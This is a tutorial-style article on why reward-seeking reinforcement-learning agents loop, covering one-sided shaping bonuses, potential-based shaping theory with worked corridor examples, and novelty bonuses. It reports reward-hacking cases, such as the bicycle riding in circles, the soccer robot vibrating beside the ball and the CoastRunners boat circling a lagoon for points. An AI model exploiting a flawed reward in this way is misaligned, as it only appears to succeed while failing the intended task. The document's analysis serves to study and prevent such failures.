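# Discouraging repetitive behaviour in reward-based agents: novelty bonuses, repetition penalties and their costs

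## How a reward-seeking agent comes to repeat itself

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that have earned more. Researchers have used the method to play backgammon, ride simulated bicycles and train language models that operate software. Such agents often fall into loops, circling through the same few positions, pressing the same button or issuing the same command repeatedly without completing the task. Designers commonly respond with an extra reward for novelty or a penalty for repetition. Both are rules of thumb, and whether they help depends on why the agent is looping. The repetition may itself earn reward, or the agent may not have learned how to escape the loop.

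### States, rewards and policies

A *state* is the situation the agent is in at a given moment: a square on a board, say, or the tilt and heading of a bicycle. An *action* is one of the moves open to it there. Each action leads to a new state and yields a *reward*, a single number that may be positive, zero or negative. Many tasks come in *episodes*, which start afresh once the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. The agent learns to maximise the *return*, the total of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

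return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second, and so on. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 on the fifth step counts for 10 × 0.99⁴, or about 9.61. With γ = 0.9, it counts for about 6.56.

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. An *optimal policy* earns the highest expected return ("expected" because chance may affect what follows an action). It is optimal for the reward the designer wrote down, which may not match what the designer intended.

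The standard theory assumes that the best decision depends only on the current state, so a policy needs no memory. If actions have fixed results and the policy always picks the same action in the same state, an agent that returns to a state once will repeat the same loop for ever.

In most interesting tasks the reward comes late, and the agent has to work out which of its many moves earned it. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, borrows a remedy from animal training. A trainer who wants an animal to press a lever can feed it for approaching the lever, which is quicker than waiting for it to press the lever by chance. The equivalent for a program is a *shaping reward*, an extra reward F that the designer adds to the task reward R, so that the agent learns from R + F. In Laud's version the trainer also penalises movement away from the lever,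 and leaving out that kind of penalty caused the best-known accident in reward shaping.

### The bicycle and the ball

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a particular place. Klassen (2016) quotes their account of the first experiments in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent was rewarded whenever it got closer to the goal but was not penalised for riding away, which accidentally encouraged it to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. It gained reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and lost none on the rest. Circles of a certain radius are also very stable paths for a bicycle, which made the behaviour easy to keep up.

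Retellings have confused the bicycle's path. *ELLA* (2021), a paper on guiding agents with language instructions, describes the bicycle as circling the goal. That path could not have earned a reward, because a bicycle on a circle centred on the goal never gets any closer to it.

A soccer-playing robot that David Andre and Astro Teller were training reportedly fell into a tighter loop. Possession matters in soccer, so they rewarded the robot for touching the ball, and it learned to stay beside the ball and "vibrate", touching it as often as possible. The forum post *Examples of AI's behaving badly* attributes the story to a personal communication to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The anecdote includes no reward sizes or training details, but the mechanism is the same as in the bicycle example. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some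 well-known "bugs" in shaping to the form of the extra reward, and showed that a different form, potential-based shaping, leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

*Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) describes a soccer team whose scoring scheme prevents this problem. The team was produced by genetic programming, which breeds programs by recombination and mutation, and was scored on whole games. Kicking the ball counted towards the score only up to a fixed maximum per game, which the scheme then scaled down to a hundredth, while a goal was worth a full point. Each item in the scheme outweighed all the lesser items combined, so no amount of kicking could make up for not scoring a goal.

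An agent can also earn reward by looping when nobody has added a shaping reward. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress round the course. The agent in OpenAI's December 2016 post *faulty reward functions* found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. It scored well without finishing the race.

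The simplest way for an agent to repeat itself is to stand still, and designers still have to guard against this. *CycleRL* (2026) trains a bicycle controller in simulation for use on a real bicycle, and gives a constant reward for every time step that the bicycle remains operational. Because an agent could rely on that reward alone, the designers gave more weight to holding the commanded speed and heading, to keep the agent from settling on a "stand-still" policy.

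### A corridor in which looping is optimal

A small example shows how much reward an agent can collect by looping. An agent starts in a corridor, 5 steps from a goal, and each action moves it one step forward or back. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal, but sets no penalty for a step away from it. The discount factor is 0.99 and there is no time limit.

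An agent that walks straight to the goal collects five bonuses and then the prize:

(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴) + 10 × 0.99⁴ = 4.90 + 9.61 = 14.51

An agent that steps forward, then back, then forward again, and never stops, collects a bonus on every second step:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) = 50.25

Stepping back and forth at the start earns the agent more than three times as much as completing the task. It can earn slightly more, 51.73, by first walking four steps towards the goal, collecting a bonus for each, and then stepping back and forth. When the agent is one step from the goal, finishing would earn 11, while continuing to loop earns 49.75. The optimal policy for this reward is therefore to loop right beside the goal.

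| Behaviour | Bonus, γ = 0.99 | Bonus, γ = 0.9 | No bonus, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To and fro at the start, for ever | 50.25 | 5.26 | 0 |
| Four steps forward, then to and fro beside the goal | 51.73 | 6.55 | 0 |
| Straight to the goal | 14.51 | 10.66 | 9.61 |

Whether finishing is optimal depends on the size of the prize and the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the prize would have to be more than about 48.75. With the prize left at 10, finishing is optimal only when γ is below about 0.956. As γ approaches 1, the value of the loop grows without limit, so no fixed prize stays large enough. Klassen illustrates this with a toy bicycle problem that has no discounting. Every ordinary step loses 1 point, a step in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. One step forward and one step back leave the bicycle a point better off, and nothing in the reward limits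 how often it can repeat this.

Agents do find such loops in practice. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, built a minimal version of the bicycle problem on a 20 by 20 grid. The agent started in one corner, with the goal in the opposite corner, and received a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. They also used γ = 0.99, so alternating right and left forever is worth 50.25, as in the corridor. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent with this bonus got worse at reaching the goal as training went on, because it had discovered a cycle that repeatedly collected the bonus.

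In the same paper's second task, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart and received a bonus of 0.1 for pushing the cart towards the side on which the pole was leaning. This bonus was just as crude but did less damage, probably because the agent can keep collecting it only while the pole stays up, which is the goal of the task. An endlessly repeatable bonus does harm when the task requires the agent to stop.

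### Loops that pay and loops that do not

Without the bonus, the only reward in the corridor is the 10 at the goal. An agent may still step back and forth at the start forever, although this earns it nothing. This can happen if it keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state, starts every estimate at zero, and always takes the action with the highest estimate. If it breaks ties in favour of "forward" at the starting position and "back" at the next one, it steps forward, then back, then forward again. Every reward it receives is zero, so the updates leave its estimates at zero and it never reaches the goal.

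The same repeated movements can have different causes. A *rewarded loop* is a cycle of behaviour that earns more total reward, as specified, than finishing the task, so the agent is doing what it is rewarded for. An *unrewarded loop* is a cycle that earns no more than finishing would, and the agent stays in it because it has learned badly or does not use its own history.

Bad learning is the simpler of these causes. *On the convergence of cycle detection for navigational reinforcement learning* (2015) starts from an agent whose policy may lead to no reward, so that it runs in cycles. *Learning with Value-Ramp* (2016) calls these "rewardless cycles" and adds that the layout of the task can be part of the cause, because after collecting a reward the agent may land in a state that can hold it for an arbitrary length of time.

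Neglect of history needs a different example. Imagine a robot that is looking for a key in one of two rooms off a hallway, and whose policy takes only the current camera image as its state. It searches the left-hand room, finds nothing and comes back out. The hallway looks exactly as it did the first time, so a fixed policy sends the robot left again. Further training on the same images will not give that policy a way to tell the two visits apart. It needs a record of where it has been, or at least some randomness in its choices. (Language-model agents that reissue a failed command present a related puzzle, since the record of the failure is often right there in their input.)

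### Telling them apart

Stepping to and fro looks the same in both corridors, so a designer can't tell why the agent loops just by watching it. The designer can find out by writing down the reward exactly as the agent receives it, with every bonus and penalty included, and comparing the return from looping with the return from finishing. In the corridor with the bonus, looping returns 50.25 and finishing returns 14.51, so the reward favours looping. Without the bonus, looping returns 0 and finishing returns 9.61, so an agent that still loops has a learning problem. Where the task is too complicated for algebra, the designer can script both behaviours in the simulator and add up the discounted rewards. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues argue for simple sanity checks in a similar spirit. They developed eight, applied them to published reward functions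 for self-driving cars, and found flaws in almost all of them.

Any comparison of the returns from looping and finishing has to use the discount factor from training. At γ = 0.9, the to-and-fro agent's bonuses come to 5.26, against 10.66 for finishing, so an agent stuck in that loop has learned badly, even if the bonuses drew it in. Time limits also matter, because in the original corridor the to-and-fro agent overtakes the finisher's 14.51 only on its 33rd step. If every episode stopped after 30 steps, that loop would be the poorer choice. The estimate for finishing should also include a realistic chance of failure. An agent whose bicycle falls over on half its attempts to reach the goal earns much less than the full prize on average.

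A subtler mistake is to compare finishing only with the loop the agent is in. The relevant comparison is with the best loop that anyone can find. At γ = 0.96, walking to the goal earns 13.11, stepping back and forth at the start of the corridor earns 12.76, and looping beside the goal earns 14.17. A designer who checked only the loop at the start might conclude that the reward is sound and the agent needs more training, but a better-trained agent would leave that loop and settle in the one beside the goal.

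### Why a cure for one may not touch the other

More training and wider exploration are the natural remedy for an unrewarded loop. Once the agent in the bonus-free corridor finds the goal by chance, its estimates start to change, and it begins to rate walking forward above dithering. The same remedy makes a rewarded loop worse. The grid agent of Harutyunyan and colleagues became worse at the task because it was learning to collect more reward.

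Cycle detection shows the mismatch even more clearly. The algorithm in *On the convergence of cycle detection for navigational reinforcement learning* keeps a set of the states that the agent has visited since its last reward, and empties it at each new reward. If the agent returns to a state in the set, the algorithm picks a random action, which gives the agent a chance to break out of the cycle. In the bonus-free corridor, the second visit to the starting position triggers a random move. In the corridor with the bonus, the agent collects a reward on every lap, so the algorithm never detects the cycle and the agent loops for ever.

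Changes to the reward, by contrast, can end a rewarded loop but may not help an agent whose reward already favoured finishing. A penalty of 1 for each backward step cuts the value of stepping to and fro from 50.25 to 0.50, so the agent in the rewarded loop does better by finishing. *ELLA* limits the bonus that an agent can earn per instruction in each episode, expressly to prevent cycles. A similar rule in the corridor, one bonus per position per episode, would leave the to-and-fro agent with a single point. Raising the prize from 10 to 100 would also make finishing the better choice. But if an agent has never reached the goal, a prize of 100 leaves its estimates at zero, just as a prize of 10 did.

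Penalties on repetition appeal largely because they can act on both kinds of loop. *Cyclophobic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats cycles as a sign of redundant exploration and gives the agent a negative reward for them, so that it moves on to more promising parts of the state space. The difficulty is setting the size of the penalty. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.1 for every step into a position already visited in the episode. This is enough in the corridor without the bonus, because the estimates for the looping actions drop below zero while those for the untried actions stay at zero, so the agent tries one of them. In the corridor with the bonus, the same penalty lowers the value of stepping back and forth by 9.9 to 40.35, which is still far more than the 14.51 for reaching the goal.

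## Conservative shaping and why it creates no rewarded loops

Looping paid in the corridor because the bonus charged nothing for a step away from the goal. *Conservative shaping*, or potential-based shaping, closes that gap by charging for the way back. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is usually a rough measure of how promising the state is. A step from s to the next state s′ then earns the shaping reward

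F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. The designer doesn't have to choose a separate penalty for retreating, because the potentials already determine it.

### Adding up the shaping rewards

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its shaping rewards, discounted in the usual way, add up to

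(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last. A sum that collapses like this is said to telescope. After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows. Over an infinite path, shaping therefore adds −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

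In the corridor, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal: −5 at the start, −4 one step on, and 0 at the goal. With γ = 0.99, the first step forward earns 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, and stepping back again earns 0.99 × (−5) + 4 = −0.95. An agent that walks straight to the goal receives 1.04, 1.03, 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00, which sum to exactly 5 after discounting. Stepping back and forth forever also earns a discounted total of 5.

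| Behaviour, γ = 0.99 | Task reward | Conservative shaping | Total | Total with the old bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To and fro at the start, for ever | 0 | 5 | 5 | 50.25 |
| Four steps forward, then to and fro beside the goal | 0 | 5 | 5 | 51.73 |
| Straight to the goal | 9.61 | 5 | 14.61 | 14.51 |

Finishing now wins by 9.61, the same margin as with no shaping at all.

A single lap can still earn a small reward. One step forward and one step back earn 1.04 − 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.10, and an agent that stands still at the start earns 0.05 per step. Accounts of the method often omit this. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) describes the guarantee as meaning that no cycle yields a net benefit from shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states more carefully that steps round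 a cycle may carry positive rewards, but no policy can raise its return by looping, because shaping adds the same total to every policy. The looping agent collects its 5 in ever smaller amounts, while the agent that walks to the goal has collected the same 5 after five steps.

### The theorem in both directions

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that conservative shaping is safe in every task, and that no other form of F is guaranteed to be.

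The safety half (sufficiency) holds for any task reward and any rules about which states follow which actions. If F has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the shaped task and the original have exactly the same optimal policies. Klassen sets out a short proof. Write Q*(s, a) for the best expected return available after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the next reward and everything after it:

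Q*(s, a) = expected value of [R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the bracket. The result is the Bellman equation for the reward R + F, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. So shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), and the best action stays the best. The same identity holds for any fixed policy, which means that a nearly optimal policy in the shaped task is also nearly optimal in the original.

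Without discounting (γ = 1), the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches a final state where rewards stop. In Klassen's undiscounted bicycle problem, a potential that rises by 3 at each position subtracts an extra 3 points for the step back, so a lap that gained 1 point under the one-sided bonus now loses 2.

*Robusta* (2021), a paper on choosing input features for machine learning, restates the other half (necessity): if F does not have the conservative form, there are some transition rules and some task reward for which no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original. This result is easy to overstate, because the designer's own task may be unaffected. In the corridor, for instance, the one-sided bonus is harmless if the prize is 100.

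The original proof also assumes that the designer knows nothing about how the world works, so any state might follow any other. Designers usually know more, such as that a robot in a grid cannot move from one corner to the opposite one in a single step. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) showed that the result still holds with much of this knowledge, provided that wherever two different next states are possible, there could be actions that let the agent choose between them. A designer who knows that the world is a grid, but not where the walls are, still has no safe alternative to the conservative form. Both versions of the result cover only shaping rewards that depend on a single step. They do not cover rewards that depend on the agent's history, so they do not rule out methods that rewrite novelty bonuses to keep the optimal policies.

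### Why the word is "conservative"

The term "conservative" comes from physics, where it describes a force whose work on an object depends only on where the object starts and ends. Gravity, for example, does no net work on a hiker who leaves the car park and returns to it, whatever route the hiker takes, because the hiker has gained no height. The one-sided corridor bonus behaves like a force that pushes the hiker on the way out and vanishes on the way back, and so does work on every circuit.

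Jenner and colleagues apply the idea to rewards. They call a reward function conservative if any two infinite paths from the same starting state have the same return. They prove that a reward function is conservative exactly when it has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with a bounded Φ, and that adding such a function to any task reward is *optimality-preserving*, meaning that it does not change the set of optimal policies. The analogy with physics is slightly inexact because, with discounting, two finite paths between the same two states are guaranteed to have equal totals only if they also take the same number of steps.

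### What happens at the end of an episode

When an episode stops after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the return, and the agent's choices affect which state it stops in. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the shaped agent prefers the state with no reward. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, but that only moves the problem back a step, since the states just before the end can differ in the same way. Setting Φ to zero wherever an episode ends solves the problem, because the last step then cancels the accumulated potential.

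Neglecting this rule can create a rewarded loop. Suppose we subtract 20 from every potential in the corridor, so that Φ runs from −25 at the start to −20 at the goal. Endless looping now earns 25. Walking to the goal earns 25 − 0.99⁵ × 20 = 5.98 in shaping rewards and 9.61 for the prize, a total of 15.59, so the agent does better to loop. This happens because the offset adds 0.2 to the reward for every step, and the agent stops receiving it on reaching the goal. With Φ = 0 at the goal, the final step gives the agent the discounted total of the shaping rewards it would have received by looping forever from that point. Both behaviours then earn 25 in shaping rewards, and walking to the goal is again better by 9.61.

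Grześ also applies the rule to time limits, so if training cuts an episode short in an ordinary state, that state's potential counts as zero on that occasion. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, kept the ordinary potential at their limit of 324 steps, arguing that the leftover term is then tiny, at most 0.99³²⁴ ≈ 0.04 times the largest potential. That is reasonable for long episodes, but with a limit of 30 steps the factor would be 0.74, which is too large to ignore.

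### Loops that remain

Conservative shaping preserves the optimal policies, even when the task reward makes a bad policy optimal. If the one-sided bonus were part of the corridor's task reward, adding the potential would raise the best loop's return from 51.73 to 56.73 and the return of the walk to the goal from 14.51 to 19.51, so looping would still be optimal. Similarly, if circling is the best way to score in CoastRunners, no potential can stop the boat from circling.

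Whether shaping breaks an unrewarded loop, however, depends on the choice of Φ. Without a bonus, the agent in the corridor stepped to and fro with its estimates stuck at zero. Now suppose it has the potential −distance and a *learning rate* of 0.1, so that each estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the latest evidence. Stepping forward raises the estimate for that action to 0.104, and stepping back lowers the estimate for that action to about −0.08. When the agent next reaches the cell it stepped back from, the untried forward action, still at zero, looks better, so the agent moves on.

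A potential of zero everywhere would have changed nothing for the agent, and a potential that rose with distance from the goal would have steered it the wrong way, even though the optimal policy would be the same in all three cases. A constant positive potential contains no information about the route, but it slightly reduces the reward for every ordinary step, so the actions the agent has tried soon look worse than those it has not.

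Wiewiora's result explains why. A learner that keeps a table of estimates and receives conservative shaping makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping but starts with Φ(s) added to every estimate for state s. If the learner chooses actions by comparing estimates within a state, as most do, the two behave identically. For such learners, conservative shaping is equivalent to setting the initial estimates. High initial estimates encourage exploration, because whenever an action turns out worse than estimated, the agent switches to an untried one. Initial estimates below the true values can make the time needed to find a goal grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

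### Who supplies the potential

The ideal potential for each state is its optimal value, the expected return from that state under the best policy. An optimal action then earns a shaped reward of zero on average, and a suboptimal action earns less, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. But finding these values requires solving the task first.

In practice people use approximations. Klassen presents a grid experiment from the 1999 paper in which moves succeed with probability 0.8 and otherwise go in a random direction. The potential is minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for the wasted moves. When the agent also has to collect numbered flags in order, the potential depends on how many it has collected.

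Newer work tries to automate the choice of Φ. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) derives Φ from the judgements of a model that handles both images and text, and keeps improving Φ during training. This is compatible with the theorem if each state's potential is the same when the agent leaves as when it arrived. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) uses a learned model that scores camera images as the potential for eight simulated robot-arm tasks, with the caveat that the guarantee does not apply because an image shows only part of the state. That caveat may be too strict, because the telescoping sum works with any numbers attached to the states along the path, and the score is a function of the state if the state fully determines the image. Differences between successive scores also appear in rewards for language-model reasoning.

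### What happens in training

The theorem describes which policies are best once learning is complete, but it does not guarantee that learning will be faster or will succeed in the time available.

Even adding a constant to the potential can affect whether the agent escapes a loop, although the optimal policy stays the same. Consider the corridor with Φ = −distance and a learning rate of 1, which is a legitimate setting when nothing is random. The estimate for stepping back becomes −0.95 + 0.99 × 1.04 = 0.08. This is above the untried action's estimate of zero, so the agent stays in its loop forever. If 5 is added to the potential everywhere except at the goal, the estimate becomes −1 + 0.99 × 0.99 = −0.02, and the agent leaves the loop.

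Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this dependence systematically. On a 25 by 25 grid, they used the exact optimal values as Φ, the best guidance a potential can give. When the agent's estimates started at −1 or 1, it had not converged after 100,000 training steps. When they started at 0, it improved quickly but took much longer to settle, and starting at 0.01 removed this delay. They then derived the constant offset that compensates for the initial estimates and the ordinary step reward. With a reward only at the goal, the agent reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when the offset matched its initial estimates.

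The correction can itself reward the wrong behaviour. When each step carried a 1-point penalty, the matching offset made the potentials strongly negative, so the agent received a large positive reward for hitting the time limit, where Φ must be zero. Some runs converged very quickly, but others got stuck collecting that reward. The problem did not recur in Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The best results there came from lowering the potential by 100, which at γ = 0.99 cancels the 1-point penalty per step.

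Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared conservative shaping with a one-sided bonus. Their agent had to cross a 9 by 9 grid through a single gap in a line of either wall or lava. It could see only a small patch of squares and had no memory. They tested a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal, another based on the shortest walkable path, and a bonus that rewarded straight-line progress without penalising retreat. Each entry below summarises ten runs.

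| Task and size of view | No shaping | Straight-line Φ | Shortest-path Φ | One-sided bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7: final success | 76% | 61% | 93% | 0% |
| Lava, 5 × 5: final success | 71% | 71% | 89% | not run |
| Wall, 7 × 7: final success | 100% | 97% | 98% | 0% |
| Wall, 5 × 5: final success | 96% | 93% | 68% | not run |

None of the 20 agents with the one-sided bonus learned the task, and nearly all their test episodes ended in loops. Stepping back and forth forever between two neighbouring squares was worth up to about 2.0, comparable with the return from reaching the goal. The straight-line potential used the same distance information in conservative form and avoided this failure, but it did not reliably outperform no shaping. The straight-line potential directs agents through the lava, whereas the shortest-path potential directs them to the gap.

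Both potentials also caused more deaths early in training. They were negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, so a step into the lava brought a positive shaping reward. Halfway along the route, dying earned about 0.5 immediately, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. The difference cancels over a whole episode, but early in training the agent learns from individual steps. With the larger view, 53% of early training episodes ended in lava under the straight-line potential, compared with 23% without shaping.

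The weak result in the last row of the table came from loops. Three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned to cross the wall, although every agent without shaping did. Their discounted reward did not favour looping, so these loops were unrewarded. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small rewards a negative potential gives for standing still, so they repeated the experiment with the potential raised by 1, which turns those rewards into penalties. Two of ten agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

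Other recent results are mixed. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) used exactly computed optimal values as the potential in a simulated trading game. The average payoff rose by 1.57 (95% interval −5.00 to 8.14), but it improved in only three of five paired runs. In a grid task with safety rules, *RECREG* (2026) found that an automatically generated potential made learning slightly less stable and led to a suboptimal policy. Both experiments are small, but they suggest that preserving the optimal policy does not ensure that an agent will find it.

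The clearest practical benefit so far may be easier tuning. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to run, with extra rewards for staying upright, keeping its body at a set height and moving its legs symmetrically. They compared adding these rewards directly with using the same quantities as potentials. Potentials sped up learning only marginally, but the final variance across ten runs was 0.946, against 1.905 with direct rewards and 2.025 with neither. When they varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, performance changed far less with potentials than with direct rewards. Heavily weighted direct rewards led the robot to perfect its posture and neglect running.

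The guarantee does not strictly apply to that experiment. Jeon and colleagues found that learning was unstable with γ in the shaping formula, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while still discounting the returns. In the corridor, this gives a bonus of 1 for each step forward and a penalty of 1 for each step back. It adds 0.50 to the return from looping at the start, 3.46 to the return from looping beside the goal and 4.90 to the return from finishing, whereas the exact formula adds 5 to each. The error happens to favour the goal here, but in general it rewards the agent for lingering in states with a high potential, which can create a rewarded loop if the potential is large enough.

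## Novelty bonuses that fade with familiarity

Conservative shaping needs a potential that points towards the goal, so the designer has to know where the goal is. When the designer doesn't know, the usual alternative is to reward the agent for going somewhere new. A *lifelong novelty bonus* is a shaping reward for states the agent has rarely visited over the whole of training, and it shrinks as those states become familiar. A weight β (beta) sets its size relative to the task reward. Because the bonus depends on everything the agent has done before, the guarantee for conservative shaping does not cover it.

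### Four ways to measure novelty

The simplest method is to count. Each time the agent enters a state s, the program adds 1 to a counter n(s) and pays the agent

bonus = β / √n(s)

With β = 1, the agent earns a bonus of 1 on its first visit, 0.71 on its second, 0.5 on its fourth and 0.1 on its hundredth.

Exact counts are useless when the state is an image, because a video-game screen hardly ever repeats pixel for pixel. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) used *pseudo-counts* instead. The program keeps a density model, which assigns each screen a probability based on the screens so far. When a screen appears, the program notes its probability ρ, trains the model on that screen once, and notes the new probability ρ′. If the screen had appeared N times out of n, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives the formula that Taïga, Fedus and colleagues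 (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, set out:

pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For example, if ρ is 0.02 and ρ′ is 0.0297, the pseudo-count is 2, as if the screen had appeared twice in 100 observations. The bonus in the 2016 paper was 0.05/√(pseudo-count + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely new screen and about 0.05 for one with a pseudo-count of 1.

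A third method rewards surprise. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) trains three networks. One turns each screen s into a short list of numbers φ(s). Another guesses which action led from one screen to the next, and its training pushes φ to keep only those features that the agent's actions influence. The last predicts φ(s′) from φ(s) and the action. The bonus is the squared error of that prediction:

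bonus = β × ‖predicted φ(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

After each step the networks train on what happened, so the error falls as the agent repeats itself.

*Random network distillation* (RND) also uses a prediction error, but the prediction has nothing to do with what happens next. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a target network f whose weights they set at random and never change. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's output for every screen the agent sees. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs:

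bonus = β × ‖predictor(s) − f(s)‖²

The target's output is meaningless, but the predictor can match it only on screens similar to those it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar screen. Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits, using zeros as the familiar states and another digit as the rare one. The more examples of the rare digit in the training data, the smaller the error on new examples of it. Because the raw errors vary greatly between games and during training, the program also divides each bonus by a running estimate of how much the bonus returns vary.

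### Breaking an unrewarded loop

In the earlier corridor with no bonus from the designer, the agent steps back and forth between the start and the next position. Suppose it has entered each of them 100 times, and we add a count bonus with β = 1. Stepping back once more earns a bonus of just under 0.1, while stepping forward to the third position, which the agent has never entered, earns 1. An agent that knows where each move leads and takes the one with the larger bonus therefore moves forward. The same comparison applies at every new position, so after four such steps the agent reaches the goal and receives the prize of 10 for the first time. The prize then gives it a reason to finish even after the bonus has faded.

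An agent that learns only from its own experience needs more than a novelty bonus. The learner in the original example starts every estimate at zero and always takes the action with the highest estimate. It never enters the third position, so it never receives the bonus there. The small bonuses for the two familiar positions raise its estimates for the looping actions above zero, which makes the loop more attractive than before.

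The bonus therefore has to work alongside another source of exploration. One option is *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Taïga and colleagues used ε-greedy exploration with all their bonuses. A random step can take the agent to the third position, and the bonus there encourages it to return. Another option is to start the estimates high, so that the agent favours actions it hasn't tried.

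### Why a rewarded loop survives

In the corridor with the designer's one-sided bonus, the agent earns 1 for each lap, however many it has done. The novelty bonus with β = 1 falls to 0.1 after 100 visits and 0.01 after 10,000. Even if every position on the way to the goal is new, novelty adds only 4.90 to the 14.51 for finishing, for a total of 19.41, compared with 50.25 for looping at the start.

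A larger weight gives only a brief improvement. Suppose the agent has looped between the two positions at the start for so long that they have almost no novelty left, while the rest of the corridor is new. With β = 10, the first walk to the goal is worth 53.52, more than the 50.25 for looping at the start. The second walk is worth 42.09, so looping is again the better option. Exploration can also lead the agent to the better loop beside the goal.

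A lifelong bonus eventually fades and leaves the agent with only the task's reward, so it cannot permanently stop the agent from repeating a loop that earns that reward. Fading is an advantage when the task's reward is sound, because the bonus helps the agent find the goal and then stops influencing its choices.

### How fast the bonus should fade

For small tasks, theory gives fairly precise answers about the rate of fading. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, studied an algorithm called MBIE-EB, which counts how often the agent has taken each action a in each state s. It keeps the average reward R̂ for that action and the observed frequency T̂ of each next state. On every step it solves

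Q̃(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) max Q̃(s′, a′) + β / √n(s, a)

where the sum runs over the possible next states, and takes the action with the highest Q̃. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), and the algorithm gives that value to every untried action.

Strehl and Littman proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of optimal on all but a limited number of steps. (Here ε is a margin of error, unrelated to ε-greedy.) With |S| states and |A| actions, and leaving out logarithmic factors, that number grows as

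|S|² |A| / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁶)

The proof relies on optimistic estimates, which almost certainly never fall below the true optimal values if β is large enough. The agent's policy is then either nearly as good as estimated or quite likely to lead to an action the agent has tried fewer than m times, for some large number m. The agent can take such actions only a limited number of times, because each stops qualifying after m tries.

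Fading matters because the bonus has to become too small to distort the agent's choices. After m tries the algorithm stops updating its counts, and a bonus of β/√m remains. An agent that collects this on every step gains a total of

β / (√m (1 − γ))

and the proof needs m to be large enough to keep this below a quarter of ε. With β = 1 and γ = 0.99, the total is 10 after 100 tries and still 1 after 10,000. Getting it down to 0.1 takes a million tries. A bonus that stayed constant would never meet the condition.

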